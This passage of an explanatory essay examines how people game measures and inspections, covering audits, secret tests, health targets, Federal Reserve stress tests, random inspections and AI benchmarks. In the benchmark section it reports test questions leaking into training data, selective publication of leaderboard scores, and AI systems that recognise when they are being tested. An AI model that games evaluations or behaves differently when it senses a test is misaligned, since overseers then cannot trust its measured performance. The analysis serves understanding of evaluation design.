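An assigned auditor with a guaranteed fee may also have little reason to work hard. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop around for high ratings but argues that ending the practice would not by itself make ratings accurate. In Gujarat, the accuracy bonus dealt with this problem, which was practical because an engineer could measure the same chimney again ten days later. Nobody can check a bond rating that quickly. Sound borrowers sometimes default and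 weak ones sometimes repay, so judging an agency takes many bonds and several years. When accuracy takes this long to judge, assignment would remove the reward for leniency without adding one for good work.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner air and water were worth $7,300. They stress that the figures are tentative, and the estimate leaves out some of what plants spent to cut pollution.

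The hardest problem is that someone has to run the system. Software can draw the auditors' names, but people decide which auditors are eligible, how much they earn and what happens to their reports. Debadityo Sinha of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy told Mongabay India that the agency in charge of India's new auditors could become "pliant to industry or government pressures" if it is not independent. The ministry appoints that agency, can give it instructions and can dismiss it early. If an auditor and a government official disagree about a site, the official's report prevails. The Law and Other Things article *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises this rule for reducing auditors to advisers. The rule also means that a company could undo an honest audit by winning over one official.

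Assignment therefore makes influencing an individual auditor (the third step on the scale of escalation) less useful to a plant, and changing the rules (the fourth step) more useful to an industry. Publishing the draw, the fees and the reports would make such influence easier to notice. In the experiment, the colleges that did the backchecks were certified to audit a different class of plants, so they had no business to win from the plants they checked. But Duflo and colleagues studied only two years, and they warn that over a longer period even backcheckers might begin to collude with auditors.

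## Do secret or changing measures prevent gaming?

Plants in Gujarat could still clean up just for audit day, even with assigned auditors. An overseer can make this harder by hiding part of the measure, or by changing it before people have adapted to it. Schools do both when they write a new exam every year and keep the questions secret until the exam starts.

### When a secret test works better

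Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compared pupils preparing for a test with drivers deciding whether to speed. He found that the best rule depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are.

Suppose a course has 100 topics, the exam covers ten of them, and learning a topic takes a pupil 1 unit of effort. Failing a tested topic carries a penalty equal to 15 units. If the school keeps the ten topics secret, each topic has a one-in-ten chance of appearing, so skipping one carries an average penalty of 1.5 units. That is more than the effort of learning it, so the pupil learns all 100. If the school announces the ten topics, she learns those and ignores the other 90.

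Now suppose the penalty for failing a tested topic is only 5. If the topics are secret, the average penalty for skipping one is 0.5, so the student learns nothing. If the school announces the tested topics, she still learns ten.

| Cost of failing a tested topic | Topics learned for a secret test | Topics learned for an announced test |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

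More generally, let c be the effort of learning a topic, L the loss from failing it and q the share of topics on the test. The pupil learns every topic for a secret test if qL > c, and learns the tested topics for an announced test if L > c. A secret test therefore gets her to learn the whole course only if the stakes are high or the test covers much of the course.

Some pupils also find learning harder than others. If they need 3 units of effort per topic, a secret test with a loss of 15 makes them give up, while an announced one would get them to learn ten topics. Lazear concludes that schools should tell these pupils exactly what the test requires. In a mixed class, secrecy can raise the average amount learned while the weakest pupils learn nothing.

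A school could also announce a different ten topics each year. Even with a loss of only 5, pupils would cover all 100 topics in ten years, provided they remembered what they had learned. Announcing a new focus each year suits improvements that last. If a city announces that this year's restaurant inspections will concentrate on refrigeration, owners may buy better refrigerators and keep them. If the focus is handwashing, the habit may lapse when the year ends.

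Concentrating limited checks can make sense for police too. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional bursts of intense surveillance at random times, because the same effort spread thinly might be too weak to deter anyone.

### Deliberately vague rewards

An overseer can also publish everything it measures but hide how much each measure counts. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended something similar for civil service exams in 1830, so that candidates would study the whole field. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this works better than publishing the formula.

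Suppose a hospital has ten hours to divide between shortening queues and preventing infections, and only the hospital knows which is easier. If an hour on either task earns 2 points, the hospital earns 20 however it divides its time, so it does only the easier task. Now suppose a coin toss after the work is done decides which task earns 3 points an hour and which earns 1. Spending all ten hours on one task would earn either 30 points or 10, while spending five on each would earn 20 for certain, so a hospital that dislikes risk has a reason to do both.

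Keeping the formula secret doesn't always work. A hospital that doesn't mind risk will still do only the easier task and accept the coin toss, and a hospital that strongly prefers one task may do only that one. People who dislike risk also want more pay to accept the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues find that a published formula is better when the overseer already knows which task is easier, when the hospital is too little concerned about risk to do both, or when the overseer doesn't much need both tasks done.

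The comparison covers only formulas in which pay rises in a straight line with each measure, so a more complicated published formula might do better. For large organisations, the assumption about risk is probably the weak point. A frightened hospital manager may hedge, but a company with many products and wealthy shareholders has less reason to.

### Health targets in England

From 2001 the government rated each local organisation in the English health service, such as a hospital or ambulance service, from zero to three stars based on about 50 published targets. Managers knew every detail of the targets, and those with poor ratings risked public shaming and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the results up to about 2004.

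Reported performance improved. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. In March 2003, almost nobody on a waiting list for planned hospital admission in England had been waiting more than a year. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, where governments had not adopted star ratings.

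Some of this was gaming. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found signs that staff in a third of the services had altered response times to fall under the limit. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

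In 2004–05, official figures showed 96% of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. The gap suggests that gaming inflated the official figures, though some of it may reflect faulty memory or differences between patients who answered the survey and those who didn't. The improvements were still real, and LSE quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins's later verdict that waiting times in England fell "sharply and steadily".

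Bevan and Hood recommend making the measures less predictable. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are on or what speed triggers them. A known threshold is especially weak against someone determined to deceive. Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients, would have stood out by 1988 in a statistical analysis of deaths at his practice. Bevan and Hood think he would probably have kept his killings below the threshold if he had known it.

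Bevan and Hood had no trial of unpredictable targets to draw on, so the English evidence is much better at showing that gaming happens than at showing how to prevent it. It also points to a problem that secrecy would not solve. Hospitals supplied many of the figures that determined their own ratings, but nobody systematically audited the data. When auditors spot-checked waiting lists at 41 hospital trusts in 2002, they found errors in 19 and deliberate misreporting in three. Bevan and Hood suggest that ministers, who wanted to announce shorter queues, may have preferred not to look. Hospitals had no need to bribe these overseers, because inflated scores already benefited them.

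### Why the Federal Reserve kept its models secret

The longest public argument about a secret measure is over the stress tests that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has run on large banks since the 2008 financial crisis. The Fed invents a severe recession, uses its own models to project each bank's losses, and requires the bank to hold enough capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses) to survive.

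A bank that knew the Federal Reserve's stress-test models could look for risks they don't measure. If a model treated all loans on office buildings alike, a bank could lend against the riskiest offices, collect the higher interest and look no worse in the test. Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, said in a 2016 speech that "full disclosure would permit firms to game the system," as quoted in Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). Until 2018 the Federal Reserve described its models only in broad terms. In 2019 it began to publish some equations and to show how the models treated sample loan portfolios.

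Secrecy can also deter banks from making good loans. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) considers a bank that understands its risks better than the regulator but wants to take more risk than is good for society. Suppose the bank could earn 10 from a loan it knows to be sound, but fears a 20% chance that the secret model will rate the loan as dangerous and make the bank fail the test, which would cost it 100. The expected loss of 20 exceeds the gain, so the bank doesn't lend. If the regulator publishes the model, the bank can make sound loans safely, but it can also make bad loans whose risk the model underestimates.

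The regulator can instead keep the model secret and make the test easier. If the easier test cuts the chance of failing to 5%, the cautious bank's expected loss is 5 and it lends. But a bank that would lose only 20 by failing now faces an expected loss of 1 and may become reckless. Leitner and Williams therefore find that publishing the model is better than keeping it secret where banks differ greatly and the regulator must apply one pass mark to all of them.

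Partial disclosure can also help, even where the regulator can choose the pass mark freely. If the regulator promises to reveal its model's rating of an asset only when that rating is very favourable, a bank that hears nothing will infer a worse rating and hold back from buying the asset. But the sample portfolios that the Federal Reserve published might lead banks to all buy the assets in them, because banks know how the test will treat those assets, and the banks could then suffer losses together. All of this is theory, and the size of each effect at real banks is unknown.

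### The banks' lawsuit and the end of secrecy

Banks complained for years that their requirements jumped unpredictably from year to year. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would revise its stress tests, and the banks' trade groups sued it the same month. They argued that secret models violated due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, according to their statement in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*. The two sides paused the case the following May after the Federal Reserve agreed to disclose its models in full, as Risk.net reported in *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*.

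The proposals followed on 24 October 2025. A Federal Reserve (2025) staff memo describes documentation that would include each model's equations, variables and coefficients, its known limitations and the alternatives staff considered. The public would also be able to comment on important model changes and on each year's imaginary recession, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, welcomed the change and regretted that it had taken a lawsuit. Governor Michael Barr, her predecessor, voted against it. He expected "overly optimistic projections" because the models would become less conservative and banks would game them, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), which is published by one of the groups that sued.

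In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze banks' capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on its stress test models. Barr dissented again, arguing in his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) that public comment on the models would make the tests stagnate, and that the freeze showed this was already happening. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), the 2026 test mostly used the previous year's models.

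In that test, the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any year since a 2020 reform, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). This doesn't prove gaming, because the imaginary recession and the banks' finances change from year to year, and the banks had less to gain from a good result while requirements were frozen.

The Federal Reserve adopted the final rules in September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr opposed. It will invite comments on scenarios and important model changes every year. It will also average each bank's two most recent results, starting in 2028 so that only models that have been open to comment affect the average. The Federal Reserve expects this to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn,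 *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Barr warned that the changes would significantly weaken the tests. Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a former Federal Reserve official, wants the Federal Reserve to stop setting capital requirements with the tests and instead use them as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses.

The banks reached the top of the four-step scale by changing the rules of measurement. But they did so through a public lawsuit with a serious legal argument, and people on both sides of the Federal Reserve's vote gave reasons that others can examine. The case therefore falls well short of proving capture. Better evidence will come after 2027 if banks begin to move into assets whose risks the published models understate.

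### Is it fair to judge people by rules they cannot see?

The banks complained partly about planning, since a bank could prepare carefully and still fail. Bowman objected that a bank in that position had no meaningful way to appeal. A hidden rule also makes favouritism harder to detect, because an inspector can pass her friends and claim that they met the secret criteria.

Secret models may also be wrong. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, points out that confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking how accurate the regulator's models are. He uses data from the 2008 crisis to argue that inaccurate models could lead banks to put their resources in the wrong places at considerable cost.

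Bevan and Hood answer such objections by separating the process from its timing. The overseer publishes how it will choose the measures, keeps the choice secret until the assessment is over, and then publishes it too. A lottery can have public rules without players knowing the winning numbers in advance. Pupils who think an exam was unfair can see the paper afterwards and appeal.

Publishing a test after it has been used prevents gaming only if the next test is different. The Federal Reserve used a new hypothetical recession each year but reused much of its modelling, so publishing one year's models would have revealed much about the next year's. Independent experts bound to confidentiality could have checked the models without publishing them. This would have answered much of Kupiec's objection, but banks still could not have predicted their results.

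Requiring public comment could also lead to the stagnation Barr worries about, because consultation takes time and a regulator that must consult before changing a model will probably change it less often. Banks then get both a clearer view of the measure and longer to adapt to it. Supervisors can examine a bank's loans directly to catch it exploiting a blind spot, but they have to notice the blind spot first.

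### Test questions that AI systems have already seen

AI developers face a similar problem with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks are public, and copies spread across the web pages that developers collect as training data. A system trained on the answers can score well by reproducing them.

Test questions can leak into training data by accident. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had slipped into the training data, and it left out the BIG-bench results. BIG-bench's files included a marker string, a unique sequence of characters meant to prevent this. Developers can search for the marker and delete any file that contains it. If a finished system can recite the marker, it has probably seen some of those files. But the marker keeps the files out of training data only if developers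 filter for it, and it offers no protection once somebody copies the questions without it.

Writing new questions is a more direct check. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match a popular set of school mathematics questions. Some families of AI systems scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones or very similar ones. The leading systems of the time did about equally well on both. Leaked questions had inflated some scores, but they did not explain most of what the best systems could do.

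Other benchmarks replace their questions regularly. LiveCodeBench, for example, records when each programming problem first appeared, so researchers can limit a test to problems published after the system's training data ended. But new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes it difficult to compare this year's score with last year's.

SWE-bench Verified, a prominent public benchmark, was a useful measure of the best AI systems for about 18 months. It consists of 500 software problems from public code projects, and OpenAI helped to prepare it in August 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on it. Leading systems from several companies, including OpenAI, could reproduce details of some problems or their human-written solutions from memory. Many of the problems that systems still failed also had faulty tests that rejected correct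 answers. OpenAI competes on such scores, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the finding counted against its own results too.

### Choosing which score to publish

Fresh questions don't prevent every kind of gaming. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask two anonymous AI systems their own questions and vote for the better answer, so there is no fixed list of questions to memorise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 systems.

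Picking the best of several submissions raises a company's score even if no version is better than another. If ten equally good versions get scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points above their true level. A company that can submit only once gets no such advantage.

Companies also learn from the votes and questions they receive. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 systems with freely downloadable weights had together received less than a third. The leaderboard's operators disputed some of the paper's findings and denied that they treated developers unfairly. Private testing can legitimately help a company find the version that people prefer, but the company should then release that version. In April 2025 an experimental version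 of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second, while the version the public could download later ranked 32nd.

### Who held the FrontierMath questions?

The obvious remedy for leaked questions is a held-out test, which the developer never sees. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that were new and unpublished, which was meant to prevent leakage. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 system had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier system. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

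Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that it was keeping a separate set OpenAI had not seen. It admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known about OpenAI's role. The publicly released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. That score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released system differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI may have let the earlier one compute for longer, and the two tests used different sets of problems.

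FrontierMath was a secret test funded under something close to the auditee-pays model. Secrecy kept the questions from every developer except the one that had paid for the test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that auditors of AI companies choose their own measures and protect them against gaming. To do that, an auditor needs to write the questions and control who sees them.

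Even a properly held-out test becomes less reliable with repeated use. When an evaluator tests a system on the developer's computers, only promises or technical barriers stop the developer from keeping the questions. Each published score also reveals a little about what the test rewards, so a developer that tries many versions against the same hidden questions can gradually fit its system to them without reading any. Hiding the questions also does not prevent some AI systems from recognising that they are being tested.

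### A secret worth stealing

A secret test gives the overseer something new to sell, such as the inspection lists that KPMG obtained. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* describes research by Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt on cheating by American schoolteachers. They list getting exam papers before the test date as one way teachers may respond to pressure for high scores.

Advance warning of a test is harder to catch than a false report. If an inspector passes a dirty kitchen, a second visit can expose her false report. But if she tells the owner which day she is coming, the kitchen will be clean and her report will be accurate. Repeating the same test may give the same result, so the overseer needs a different test. The PCAOB, for example, examined ten bank audits that had not been on the stolen list.

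An overseer can limit the damage from leaks by letting fewer people know the secret and by making it useful for less time. It is safest to create the secret only when it is needed. If a computer picks the restaurant on the morning of the inspection, nobody at the city can sell a list the week before. Drawing exam questions on the day from a very large bank has a similar advantage, because stealing the bank helps a pupil little unless she learns most of it. AI systems can memorise far more than a pupil can, so a large bank protects an AI benchmark less, and its keepers may have to guard difficult questions for months or years.

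## Do random inspections deter gaming or move it elsewhere?

When a city picks restaurants to inspect at random each morning, most kitchens go unvisited on any given day, so the city has to hope that the chance of a visit makes owners keep them clean. That depends partly on how likely an inspection is, how large the penalty is, and whether owners can break the rules somewhere inspectors don't look.

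### How large must the penalty be?

Let G be what an owner gains by neglecting the kitchen, r the chance of an inspection and P the penalty if the inspector catches him. Neglect stops paying when

rP > G

If a kitchen owner gains 1,000 by breaking the rules and faces a 5% chance of inspection, the penalty has to be above 20,000 to deter him. The city could instead inspect half of all kitchens and fine offenders a little over 2,000, but that would take ten times as many inspections. Rare checks with heavy penalties therefore seem cheaper.

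Larger fines can make up for rare inspections only up to a point. A restaurant with 10,000 in the bank can't pay a fine of 20,000, so raising the fine above 10,000 does little more to deter it. Deterrence also depends on the owner's chance of paying a fine, which can be far lower than the chance of a visit. If inspectors visit 5% of kitchens, notice half of the violations there and obtain a fine for one in five of those, the owner's chance of paying is 0.5%, and the fine would have to exceed 200,000 to deter a violation that saves him 1,000.

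### When the inspector can stay at home

Inspectors respond to the people they inspect, as police respond to speeding drivers. This arithmetic instead treats the chance of inspection as independent of people's behavior, like the chance of rain. Tsebelis (1989) calls this mistake the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*.

Suppose an inspection takes time and trouble worth c to the inspector, and catching a violation is worth B to her, where B is larger than c and P is larger than G. If every owner kept a clean kitchen, she would have no reason to inspect, but if she never inspected, every owner would neglect the kitchen and she would have a reason to inspect. Neither side can settle on one course of action, so in equilibrium she inspects at random and owners neglect their kitchens at random, each at the rate that leaves the other nothing to gain by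 changing.

- An owner does equally well by cleaning or neglecting when rP = G, so r = G/P.
- The inspector does equally well by visiting or staying at home when vB = c, where v is the share of owners who neglect their kitchens, so v = c/B.

The share of neglected kitchens, c/B, does not depend on the penalty. If G is 1,000, c is 100 and B is 500, the share is 20%.

| Who sets the inspection rate | Penalty | Inspection rate | Neglected kitchens |
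|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector, day by day | 20,000 | 5% | 20% |
| Inspector, day by day | 40,000 | 2.5% | 20% |
| City, in advance | 20,000 | just over 5% | none |
| City, in advance | 40,000 | just over 2.5% | none |

When the city doubles the fine, owners at first take more care. The inspector then finds fewer violations and so visits less often, until owners are as tempted as before. To reduce violations, the city would have to make inspections cheaper or reward the inspector more for catching offenders.

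The result is fragile. If inspectors keep part of each fine, a higher penalty raises B and violations fall, but inspectors then have a reason to invent violations. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), a published exchange with Tsebelis, Bianco objected that inspectors and the people they inspect meet repeatedly. An inspector who expects to return next year might keep visiting clean kitchens to preserve her reputation for turning up.

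A city can avoid the problem by committing to an inspection rate in advance. If it promises to inspect slightly more than 5% of kitchens and owners believe it, they all do better by cleaning. The city carries out about as many inspections as before, but violations fall from 20% to none. Higher penalties also become useful again, because they let the city promise fewer inspections. In practice owners differ in what they gain from neglect, so a few would still take the risk.

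A promise of random inspections is hard to keep, because a year of clean reports makes inspections look like a waste of money. A public lottery helps, since everyone can see whether the draw took place. A legal minimum also helps, such as the requirement that the PCAOB inspect large audit firms every year.

### Village roads in Java

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested the effect of a higher chance of an audit in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road. A typical village had received about $8,800 for its project. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects, but 283 of the villages learned before construction began that theirs would certainly be audited. Olken chose these villages by randomly selecting whole subdistricts, so that news of an audit in one village would not alarm officials in a comparison village next door.

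To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked about local prices and wages, and Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with the village's accounts. He also built four short test roads from known quantities of material to account for losses other than theft.

In the comparison villages, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, against 19.2% in the villages that expected an audit. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. In one version of the analysis it fell from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8, and an effect of 4.8 points could be due to chance. But when Olken included smaller works such as culverts, the effect was about nine points in every version. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce the missing spending, since most of the villages expecting one had not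 yet seen an auditor when the engineers measured their roads.

The auditors examined the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs, and some of the corruption appears to have moved to hiring. Expecting an audit made relatives of the project's head 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials eight points more likely. On average, 30% of households in the survey had such work. Officials under scrutiny may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. Olken thinks nepotism is more likely, because villagers with many other social ties, who should also have been easy to trust, gained no significant advantage from the audits. He does not consider the evidence conclusive.

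Olken estimates that the audits still had a net benefit of about $245 per village, even when he counts the money that officials could no longer steal as a loss to them.

In Olken's study, almost a fifth of the spending went missing even when an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural faults, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing tender document. They had little or no evidence that could have convicted anyone, and the chance of a criminal penalty was close to zero. Officials had more to fear from their neighbours, because the auditors read out their findings at a village meeting. Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending went missing under the audits where the village head faced an election within two years.

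These villages knew that the auditors were coming, so the experiment tests the effect of a higher chance of inspection, not the effect of surprise. It also compares only a 4% chance with a 100% chance. Olken suggests that a chance of 25% or 50% might have achieved most of the benefit at a lower cost.

### Lotteries in Brazil and California

Brazil came closer to a real lottery. In 2003 its federal comptroller, the CGU, began to draw municipalities in public and audit how they had spent federal money. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 of them. Ten to 15 auditors spend a week or two in each place and check a random selection of projects.

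*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit, within each lottery from 2006 to 2013. The previously audited municipalities had about 8% fewer acts of corruption, but about as much mismanagement, such as badly completed documents.

Avis and colleagues looked for signs that mayors had only learned to hide corruption better. The mix of embezzlement, rigged contracts and inflated invoices stayed the same, and mayors did not shift spending towards sectors where corruption was rarer. Auditors also found no less corruption when they returned to sectors they had checked before. These findings don't rule out better hiding, but they contrast with Java, where audits led to more jobs for officials' relatives. One likely reason is that Indonesian officials received a letter explaining what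 the auditors would examine, while Brazilian mayors could not know which projects the CGU would pick.

If the draw is fair, a past audit doesn't change the odds of the next one, but it could still make a mayor behave better, partly because mayors did not know the odds. The average chance of an audit in a single lottery was 1.3%, but the number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year. Over a mayor's term, the chance ranged from about 9% in one state to 26% in another. An audit probably persuaded mayors that the risk was real. It also raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or the mayor's conviction, by 20%.

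News of audits also deterred corruption in neighbouring municipalities. Each audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with an AM radio station, but had no detectable effect in those without local media.

The 8% understates the lottery's effect if the lottery also deterred mayors who had never been audited, because those mayors make up the comparison group. An experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, which Avis and colleagues summarise, is a better test of how the risk of an audit affects behaviour. In May 2009 the CGU told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. These municipalities' risk of an audit rose by about 20 percentage points, and the share of their purchases that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

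Random selection also makes it easier to learn whether inspections work. Safety inspectors often go where people have already been hurt, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others can make inspections seem to cause injuries. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

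Levine (2012) told a House committee that the researchers found no harm to jobs, wages or sales. An employer might respond to an inspection by discouraging injured workers from making claims, but the large fall in costs suggests that serious injuries, which are hard to hide, also became rarer. As in Brazil, the study measures how an inspection affects the place inspected, but not how the threat of inspection affects everyone else.

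### What a lottery ignores

Inspectors often know which places are worth a visit, and random selection ignores that knowledge. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) measured this loss in Gujarat, through an experiment that overlapped with their test of randomly assigned auditors. They worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at 480 plants, choosing the extra visits at random, while another 480 plants received only the usual inspections. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a plant belonged to, according to the *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”*.

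Doubling the number of inspections improved compliance only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters, the plants the regulator usually punished, than the visits it chose for itself. When it used its own judgement, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year and visited those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen this way cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

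The threefold figure comes from simulations in a model that assumes the regulator wants to reduce pollution as much as it can. A captured regulator would use the same freedom to leave its friends alone. In Gujarat, though, the regulator's own choices found more extreme polluters than the lottery, so favouritism can't have been its main guide. The regulator also had poor information about which plants were dirty, and Duflo and colleagues find that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

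A regulator can combine the two methods by letting inspectors choose most visits and picking the rest at random. The random visits give every plant some chance of being inspected, and they also test the inspectors' judgement. If random visits often turn up filthy plants that inspectors had passed over, the inspectors are either badly informed or too friendly with the plants' operators.

### Cleaner air every sixth day

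Some checks are predictable and poorly targeted. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors measure the air only once every six days, on a fixed schedule that anyone can learn. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data and found that the air was dirtier on the other five days, though by only 1.6% on average. The difference disappeared where regulators had retired the monitor. Quieter weekends can't explain it, because a six-day cycle moves through the days of the week.

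The gap came from brief cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when high pollution put a city at risk of breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. Local governments are supposed to protect residents from pollution, but here they shared the polluters' interest in low pollution readings. According to the American Economic Association, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have wood product manufacturing or mining.

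Random dates would make gaming harder, provided that the monitor is running. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) examined whether local governments skip measurements when they expect bad air, by checking whether monitors tended to shut down on days when the same counties had issued pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 American monitors, they found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters that showed this pattern. They consider filling the gaps with satellite readings or with estimates from nearby monitors. Random dates are unnecessary if a sensor runs continuously and the people it measures can't turn it off.

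### Inspections that are hard to stage or buy

Surprise inspections achieve little if the inspected party can produce a good result at short notice. An Indonesian official could tidy a ledger the night before an audit, but he could not put missing gravel back into a finished road. Engineers used core samples to estimate theft that the auditors' checklists could seldom prove. Olken collected the samples only for research, so the results had no consequences for the villages. An audit system that used such samples would still need prosecutors or voters to act on the results.

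Officials also have more reason to bribe inspectors who produce solid evidence. Olken's auditors were at least partly honest, since they tended to give a village's administration lower scores where the engineers found more money missing. But he studied a single round of audits, and he warns that villages might learn to bribe auditors who kept coming back. Brazil reduces this risk by sending well-paid auditors in teams, so a mayor would have to bribe several people at once.

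Random or outside assignment does not protect an inspector from later favours. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* studies Chinese cities and the outside firms assigned to run their air monitoring stations. The assignments show no link to the cities' characteristics, and the firms don't run stations in their home cities. But a city can buy other services from the firm that measures its air, and measured pollution fell noticeably around the time that cities signed such contracts. The lower readings may reflect cleaner air or a firm that favours the city in its reporting. To find out, someone independent of both the city and the firm has to measure the same air, as the backcheckers did at Gujarat's chimneys.

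People affected by the results can also act as a check on inspectors, if officials don't choose which of them to hear. In some of the Indonesian villages, Olken's study used anonymous comment forms about the road. Missing spending fell by roughly five to nine percentage points, depending on the analysis, when schools distributed the forms. It did not fall when neighbourhood heads distributed them, and the comments were more favourable.

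## Do whistleblower protections bring out what auditors miss, and do they cover AI companies?

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing in her own organisation. A restaurant cook, for example, knows more about the kitchen than any inspector because she is there when nobody is inspecting it. She sees who fills in the refrigerator log and whether the inspector pays for lunch. If the owner has won the inspector over, she can still phone the inspector's boss.

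In the first section's inequality, a cook who might talk raises p, the chance that someone discovers a false report, without the city having to pay for a second inspection. An owner who wants to be safe has to pay everyone in the kitchen to keep quiet. But the cook depends on the owner for her wages, so she may lose more by speaking up than the inspector would by reporting honestly.

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Within days, a lawyer advising Enron emailed the company about the risks of dismissing employees who complain about accounting, and noted that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Enron kept Watkins on, but Congress had the lawyer's email when it wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

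### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Before Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated how much fraud stays hidden, they studied who exposes it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) traces who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets, from 1996 to 2004.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Regulators of particular industries | 13% |
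| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |

Employees therefore exposed about as many frauds as auditors and the SEC combined, even though it wasn't their job. The table may undercount employees, since some of the journalists probably had a source inside the company. It may also understate what auditors catch, because there is no scandal to count when an auditor makes a client correct its accounts before publication.

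Of the employees publicly named as whistleblowers, 82% said that their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to speak up. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The US government pays many medical bills, and under the False Claims Act a private person can sue a company that cheats the government and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

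### Protection, channels and rewards

American law helps corporate whistleblowers in three ways.

| Provision | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Reinstatement, back pay and other compensation after retaliation | Comes after the damage, and the employee has to win a case |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 301 | A confidential, anonymous way to reach the board's audit committee | The committee may do nothing |
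| Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 | 10% to 30% of the penalties the SEC collects, in cases worth more than $1 million | Pays late, and most tips earn nothing |

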